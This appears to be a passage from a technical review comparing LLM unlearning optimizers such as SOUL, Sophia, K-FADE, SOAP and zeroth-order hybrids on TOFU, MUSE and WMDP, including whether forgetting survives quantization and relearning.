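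r = (G + δI)⁻¹g

θ ← θ + αr/√(g·r),

where δ is a small damping constant and α sets the step size. Without damping, the predicted divergence is α²/2 whatever the length of g. The retain set therefore enters through the curvature, and there is no separate retain loss to balance.

K-FADE approximates G with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For each weight matrix, K-FAC stores two small matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It approximates the full curvature matrix with their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has 10¹² entries, while K-FAC stores two million. SOUL's diagonal stores one million but leaves out every interaction between weights.

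McKinney and colleagues re-ran SOUL with GradDiff on TOFU's 10% forget set, using SOUL's published settings. They also tested SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO), the GradDiff baseline from the TOFU benchmark, and K-FADE, which took a single step.

| Model | TOFU forget quality | Model utility | Forget ROUGE | Retain ROUGE | Real-author ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
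| GradDiff baseline | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| SOUL with GradDiff | 5.56 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The original experiments and the later re-test both found a ROUGE score of 0.02 on the forget set after unlearning with SOUL, and the re-test also produced unreadable answers. The two groups disagree about whether this is success. In the re-test, the model kept less of its other knowledge, scoring 0.45 on the retain set and 0.60 on real authors, compared with 0.60 and 0.81 in the original experiments.

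The tiny forget quality exaggerates how far SOUL is from the other methods. With 400 truth ratios from each model, the p-value is about 0.9 when the largest gap between the distributions is 4 percentage points, 0.04 when it is 10 points, and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ when it is 28 points, so SOUL's gap is about 28 points. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), a paper on another unlearning method, moves forget quality to an appendix because it is so sensitive and often extremely low. The test also doesn't distinguish between forgetting too little and forgetting too much, but SOUL's ROUGE score clearly indicates that it forgot too much.

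SOUL still scores much higher than the GradDiff baseline on utility (0.58 versus 0.07), although both almost erased the forget-set answers. The two runs may have used different settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect. But it suggests that SOUL's advantage with GradDiff isn't due only to AdamW stopping too early.

The comparison favours K-FADE in two ways. Jia and colleagues had tuned SOUL's settings for their own measures, which do not penalize over-forgetting. McKinney and colleagues tried several step sizes for K-FADE and report the model with the best product of forget quality and utility. A SOUL run that stopped earlier might have come closer to the retrained model. K-FADE's answers are not always fluent either, and one breaks down into repetitions of an author's first name. Forget quality does not reflect this because it is based on the probabilities of fixed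 answers, not the text the model writes.

### Does a better curvature estimate help?

McKinney and colleagues also compared curvature estimates within their own method, using a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on the same forget set. They took one step with a diagonal estimate, K-FAC, or a refinement of K-FAC called EK-FAC, and varied the step size. K-FAC and EK-FAC both achieved much higher forget quality than the diagonal estimate for the same change on the retain set. The diagonal estimate eventually reached high forget quality too, but with a large loss of utility.

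This is the kind of ablation that the SOUL experiments lack, and it is fairly strong evidence that interactions between weights matter for a single large step. It is weaker evidence about SOUL, which takes many small steps and can correct earlier errors. The better estimates are also slow to compute. Fitting EK-FAC took about as long as retraining on TOFU, though K-FAC was faster.

There is less evidence on how well SOUL removes hazardous knowledge. In a footnote, McKinney and colleagues mention a preliminary trial of SOUL on WMDP. For the same drop in biology scores, SOUL reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, significantly more than the other baselines did. They give no figures or settings, so readers cannot tell whether better tuning would have helped.

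A more direct comparison of the optimizers came in November 2026. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, ran AdamW and Sophia on TOFU with GradDiff, NPO and RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representations of forget-set text. They used Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights and averaged three runs of each combination. Their overall score combines memorization, privacy and utility, and a retrained model gets 0.72 to 0.74. Each cell gives the score with AdamW and then with Sophia:

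| Loss | 1B, 5% forget set | 3B, 5% forget set | 1B, 10% forget set | 3B, 10% forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.54, 0.57 | 0.57, 0.56 | 0.38, 0.58 |
| NPO | 0.54, 0.66 | 0.61, 0.71 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| RMU | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.69, 0.56 | 0.70, 0.69 |

Sophia did better than AdamW in all six comparisons on the smaller forget set, but in only one of six on the larger one. All runs lasted ten epochs, so those on the smaller set had about half as many steps. Choi and colleagues note that NPO with AdamW did not reach its target in that time. In the one comparison on the larger set where Sophia did better, AdamW had failed to forget, as in the original GradDiff experiment. Much of Sophia's advantage may therefore be that it forgets faster, and AdamW could catch up with more steps or a higher learning rate.

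Faster forgetting can also reduce the model's utility. With RMU on the 1B model and the larger forget set, Sophia raised the memorization score (higher means less memorized) from 0.68 to 0.84 but lowered utility from 0.56 to 0.36. Choi and colleagues used a different curvature estimate from SOUL's squared gradient, so they tested Sophia more than SOUL itself. They were also promoting a rival, a family of optimizers that update each weight matrix as a whole. The best of these, SOAP, matched or beat AdamW and Sophia in all twelve comparisons, which fits the finding on Phi-1.5 that treating each weight separately loses useful information.

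## Whether the forgetting lasts, and where SOUL fits in unlearning research

The main limits Jia and colleagues acknowledge are that they tested no model larger than LLaMA2-7B and did little to test whether forgotten content can come back. Their only such check was a jailbreak prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. In October 2025, researchers from the same laboratory, including Jia and Liu, tested what happens when the weights change after unlearning, and found that forgetting produced with Sophia held up worst.

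### How forgotten content comes back

Researchers mostly test whether unlearning lasts with quantization and relearning. Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, and a company that quantizes a model to deploy it may undo the unlearning by accident. Relearning is further training on a small amount of the forgotten data or related data, usually as a deliberate attack.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple form of 4-bit quantization that replaces each weight in a block with the nearest of 15 evenly spaced values. If the largest weight in the block is 0.07, the spacing is 0.01. A weight that unlearning moved by 0.001 then has about a 90% chance of rounding to the same value as before unlearning, so quantization erases most changes that small. On TOFU, SOUL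 can move a weight by at most 0.01 in total, which is one step between values in this example.

Wang and colleagues also blame curvature, arguing that unlearning tends to stop in a sharp valley of the forget loss, where a small change to the weights undoes the forgetting. On MUSE's news articles, their unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the forgotten articles before 4-bit quantization and about 54% after it. Their plot of the valley covers only two random directions among billions in weight space, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

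A model can also look robust to quantization because unlearning has ruined it. GA without a retain term had already erased both the news the model was meant to forget and the news it was meant to keep, and the model still scored 0 on both after quantization.

Relearning works because unlearning often suppresses answers without erasing what produces them. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. A high score on a relearning test may only mean that the model has learned the test examples again, if the relearning data covers the same ones. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, therefore keeps the two sets separate.

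### Do simpler optimizers forget more durably?

*Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an optimizer's "grade" as the amount of gradient information it uses. Second-order optimizers such as Sophia have the highest grade, followed by first-order ones such as Adam and its variant AdamW. Zeroth-order optimizers, which use only values of the loss, have the lowest. Compressing the gradient also lowers the grade, as in 1-bit Adam, which keeps only the sign of each weight's update.

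They ran NPO on MUSE's news and books with Sophia, Adam, 8-bit Adam and 1-bit Adam. Forgetting was about equally good with all four at first. After 4-bit quantization, much more of the forgotten content came back with Adam than with 1-bit Adam, and even more came back with Sophia.

This evidence about Sophia comes from one figure and one loss. Lang and colleagues did not include Sophia in their relearning tests. They also do not list their settings for it, so it is unclear how closely their version matches SOUL's.

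The grades also describe SOUL poorly. Many of its steps are capped, and these use only the sign of the averaged gradient, much like steps in 1-bit Adam. Choi and colleagues note that AdamW without its running averages and weight decay also uses only the gradient's sign. If the amount of information determined robustness, these optimizers should have behaved more alike than they did. Step size may matter more than the amount of information.

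Lang and colleagues suggest that compression helps because it maps slightly different weights to the same discrete values. But 1-bit Adam compresses the updates and leaves the weights in full precision, so this explanation does not work as stated.

### Zeroth-order steps and the hybrid optimizer

A zeroth-order optimizer estimates the gradient by changing the weights slightly and measuring the loss. For a loss f, a small distance μ and random directions u, the estimate is

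average over u of [f(θ + μu) − f(θ − μu)] / (2μ) × u.

Each term measures the slope in one direction. A few directions say little about billions of weights, so the estimate is very noisy.

Its average is proportional to the gradient of a smoothed loss, where the value at each point is the average loss over its neighbourhood. Suppose the loss is 0 inside a valley 0.001 wide and 1 everywhere else. Averaging over a width of 0.01 raises the bottom of the valley to 0.9, nearly erasing it. If the valley were 0.1 wide, its bottom would stay at 0. Smoothing therefore favours wide valleys, where later changes to the weights should do less harm.

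However, the smoothing may be too narrow to explain robustness to quantization. Lang and colleagues use directions of length 1, so each trial moves the weights by a total distance of only μ. Rounding 7 billion weights to a grid with spacing 0.01 moves them by about 240. The settings they report do not include μ, but it has to be small for the slope estimate to be accurate.

They propose that zeroth-order steps lead to a different region of the loss landscape, and test this by mixing the weights of two unlearned models in varying proportions. Scores stayed stable when the Adam model was mixed with models from sign-based optimizers, but not when it was mixed with the zeroth-order model. This is also weak evidence, because the zeroth-order model had forgotten less, so the scores had to change somewhere between the two.

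Lang and colleagues built a hybrid that alternates between the two optimizers to combine good forgetting with robustness. On MUSE's books, it alternates 20 Adam steps with 20 zeroth-order steps and always ends on zeroth-order steps. The table shows scores with NPO on these books before and after 4-bit quantization. The retrained model's scores come from Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge of forgotten text | Retained knowledge |
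|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8, 85.3 | 59.4, 36.8 | 66.9, 50.5 |
| Retrained | 14.3, 13.6 | 28.9, 24.1 | 74.5, 62.0 |
| Adam | 0, 48.5 | 0, 34.8 | 53.7, 51.0 |
| 1-bit Adam | 0, 30.7 | 0, 25.8 | 35.9, 52.5 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7, 16.2 | 23.9, 16.4 | 36.6, 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 54.8, 38.5 |

The contrast between 34.8 for Adam and 0 for the hybrid is almost certainly another quantization result. Lang and colleagues label the second score in the last two columns "with attack", which suggests relearning, but the original model's scores there are identical to the 4-bit scores that Wang and colleagues report.

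After 100 steps of training on forget-set text from the books, their plots show that models unlearned with the hybrid recovered much less than those unlearned with Adam, whether they used GradDiff or NPO. The hybrid also resisted relearning better than Adam on TOFU, and on WMDP's biology questions after training on 40 examples. With longer relearning on WMDP, the zeroth-order optimizer alone did better than the hybrid.

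Quantization reduced the hybrid model's retained knowledge from 54.8 to 38.5, while the Adam model's barely changed. On three general benchmarks, the original model averaged 36.2, the Adam model 27.2 and the hybrid model 25.2. The hybrid averaged lower than Adam in five of the six combinations of loss and benchmark that Lang and colleagues tested.

Its scores of zero also indicate over-forgetting, since even the retrained model scores 28.9 on knowledge of the forgotten books. After quantization, the model unlearned with Adam still reproduces far too much text verbatim, while the one unlearned with the hybrid reproduces less than a retrained model would. Reproducing too little is less of a problem for copyright than for a deletion request.

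The results on news are less clear. With NPO, quantization raised Adam's verbatim score from 0.9 to 34.0, close to the quantized original model's 34.2, while the hybrid stayed below 9. With GradDiff, the hybrid's score rose from 9.2 to 19.0, and 1-bit Adam did better at 11.8.

The hybrid's learning rate may explain part of its advantage. Lang and colleagues searched learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the hybrid, but from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for Adam. They cite earlier work in which a higher learning rate made unlearning more robust to quantization. A fairer test would give Adam the same range and compare models whose weights had changed by the same amount.

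Choi and colleagues found a counterexample to the idea that lower-grade optimizers make unlearning more robust. Their best optimizer, SOAP, uses more information than AdamW because it tracks how the gradients within each weight matrix vary together. They made TOFU models forget 10% of the data and then retrained them on a tenth of the forget set. With GradDiff, NPO and RMU, the forgotten answers were harder to extract from the SOAP models than from the AdamW ones. They suggest that SOAP moves the model's representations of forgotten text further, which takes more training to undo. This test did not include Sophia either.

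### Other ways to make forgetting last

Much early research on language-model unlearning, including NPO, changed the loss function. SimNPO, from the same laboratory as SOUL, simplifies NPO by dropping the comparison with the original model and adjusting for answer length. After SOUL and SimNPO, the laboratory worked more on making forgetting last.

One of its methods, sharpness-aware unlearning, trains the model to keep forgetting under the worst small change to its weights. With δ for that change and ρ for its maximum length, it solves

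minimize over θ: [maximum of F(θ + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + λR(θ).

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that this is meant to flatten the sharp minimum where ordinary NPO stops. In Lang and colleagues' test on the books, it reduced verbatim memorization after quantization to 30.0, compared with 48.5 for Adam. It also took 36 minutes instead of 19 and lowered retained knowledge before quantization from 53.7 to 35.2.

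*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), also from the laboratory, addresses fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, which can also bring forgotten content back. Its method uses invariant risk minimization, a technique for finding one solution that works across several datasets, and adds a penalty on solutions that such fine-tuning would undo. The paper reports that this makes unlearning resilient even to fine-tuning that was not anticipated.

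O'Brien and colleagues avoid the problem in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering unwanted text out of the pre-training data. They report that this makes openly released models resistant to tampering. A model that never learned something has no suppressed knowledge to recover, but filtering cannot help with a deletion request that arrives after training.

Curvature can also help make forgetting last. Wang and colleagues use squared gradients, the same kind of estimate SOUL uses, to find weights where the forget loss is much more sensitive than the retain loss. They simulate rounding on those weights during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. In a test on news articles using NPO with a retain term, this lowered knowledge of the forgotten articles after quantization from 51.4 to 34.3, close to the retrained model's 36.0. Retained knowledge also fell, from 48.2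 to 37.2.

*RepSelect* (2026), which chooses the internal representations to change, reports that quantization and relearning on harmless text raised the probability of forgotten biology answers by at most 0.1 points. Training on text closer to the forgotten material remained the strongest attack.

### Methods that build on SOUL

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) keeps SOUL's optimizer, Sophia, but limits which weights it can change. The method varies the activity of each neuron in the model's feed-forward layers and measures how strongly this affects the loss on forget-set answers. Sophia then updates only the neurons with the strongest effect and the attention layers.

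On TOFU with LLaMA2-7B and GradDiff, SIMU scored 0.7963 overall and SOUL 0.7957. SIMU was more accurate on the retain set (78% compared with 72.25%) but also on the forget set (20% compared with 10.25%). The higher forget accuracy is not clearly worse, since it is still close to guessing. On LUME, a benchmark of creative texts, invented personal data and real documents, SIMU scored 0.659 and SOUL 0.607. The overall scores on both benchmarks reward a low membership-inference AUC, so they reward over-forgetting, as SOUL's evaluation does.

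*Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Kudelya and Shirnin, 2025) describes a related method, entered in a competition that used LUME. They first make an influence update that protects the weights most important for the retain set, then continue with Sophia. They use LoRA to save memory.

Kudelya and Shirnin's best run on a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 overall, compared with 0.243 for GradDiff and 0.188 for NPO. It kept 48.3% accuracy on MMLU, above the competition's minimum of 37.1%, but scored 0, the lowest possible, for resisting membership inference. GA scored 0.394 overall, but its MMLU accuracy of 26.9% was close to guessing. They did not test the two stages separately, so it is unclear how much Sophia contributed to the result.

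### Looking inside the unlearned model

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026) compared how 12 unlearning methods, not including SOUL, change a model internally. The comparison used four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and the WMDP, TOFU and MUSE benchmarks.

TRIAGE averages each weight's squared gradient on a collection of text and measures how much these averages change after unlearning. It does this for the forget set, for related text that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. Selective unlearning should affect the forget set most. TRIAGE sorts the results into four classes:

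- **No-op:** almost nothing changes.
- **Partially localized:** the forget set changes more than related text.
- **Collateral dominant:** related text changes at least as much as the forget set.
- **Globally destructive:** general text changes about as much as the targeted field.

With Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, only RMU was classified as partially localized, and it changed the forget set slightly more than related text (7.1% versus 6.0%). NPO changed related text about twice as much as the forget set, and GA and GradDiff were globally destructive. These classifications can change with the model and benchmark. On MUSE's books, for example, NPO changed the forget set by 13.3% and related text by only 0.03%.

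Robustness to relearning needs to be judged alongside utility. RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten questions after relearning, while GA and GradDiff regained at most about one point because their models had already collapsed.

A change inside the model does not prove damage or lasting removal. Across the 12 methods, the internal gap between forgotten and related text had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the corresponding gap in test accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend using TRIAGE alongside ordinary benchmarks to find models that need more testing.

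They also distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, from unlearning a broader concept or ability. TOFU and MUSE's news articles mostly test untraining, WMDP tests the removal of an ability, and MUSE's books fall in between. Fine-tuning on a few invented authors may change a model only superficially, so unlearning on TOFU can succeed with a small internal change, while on WMDP a small change more likely means the method has failed. SOUL's largest gain was on TOFU, and its only reported trial on WMDP is in McKinney and colleagues' footnote.
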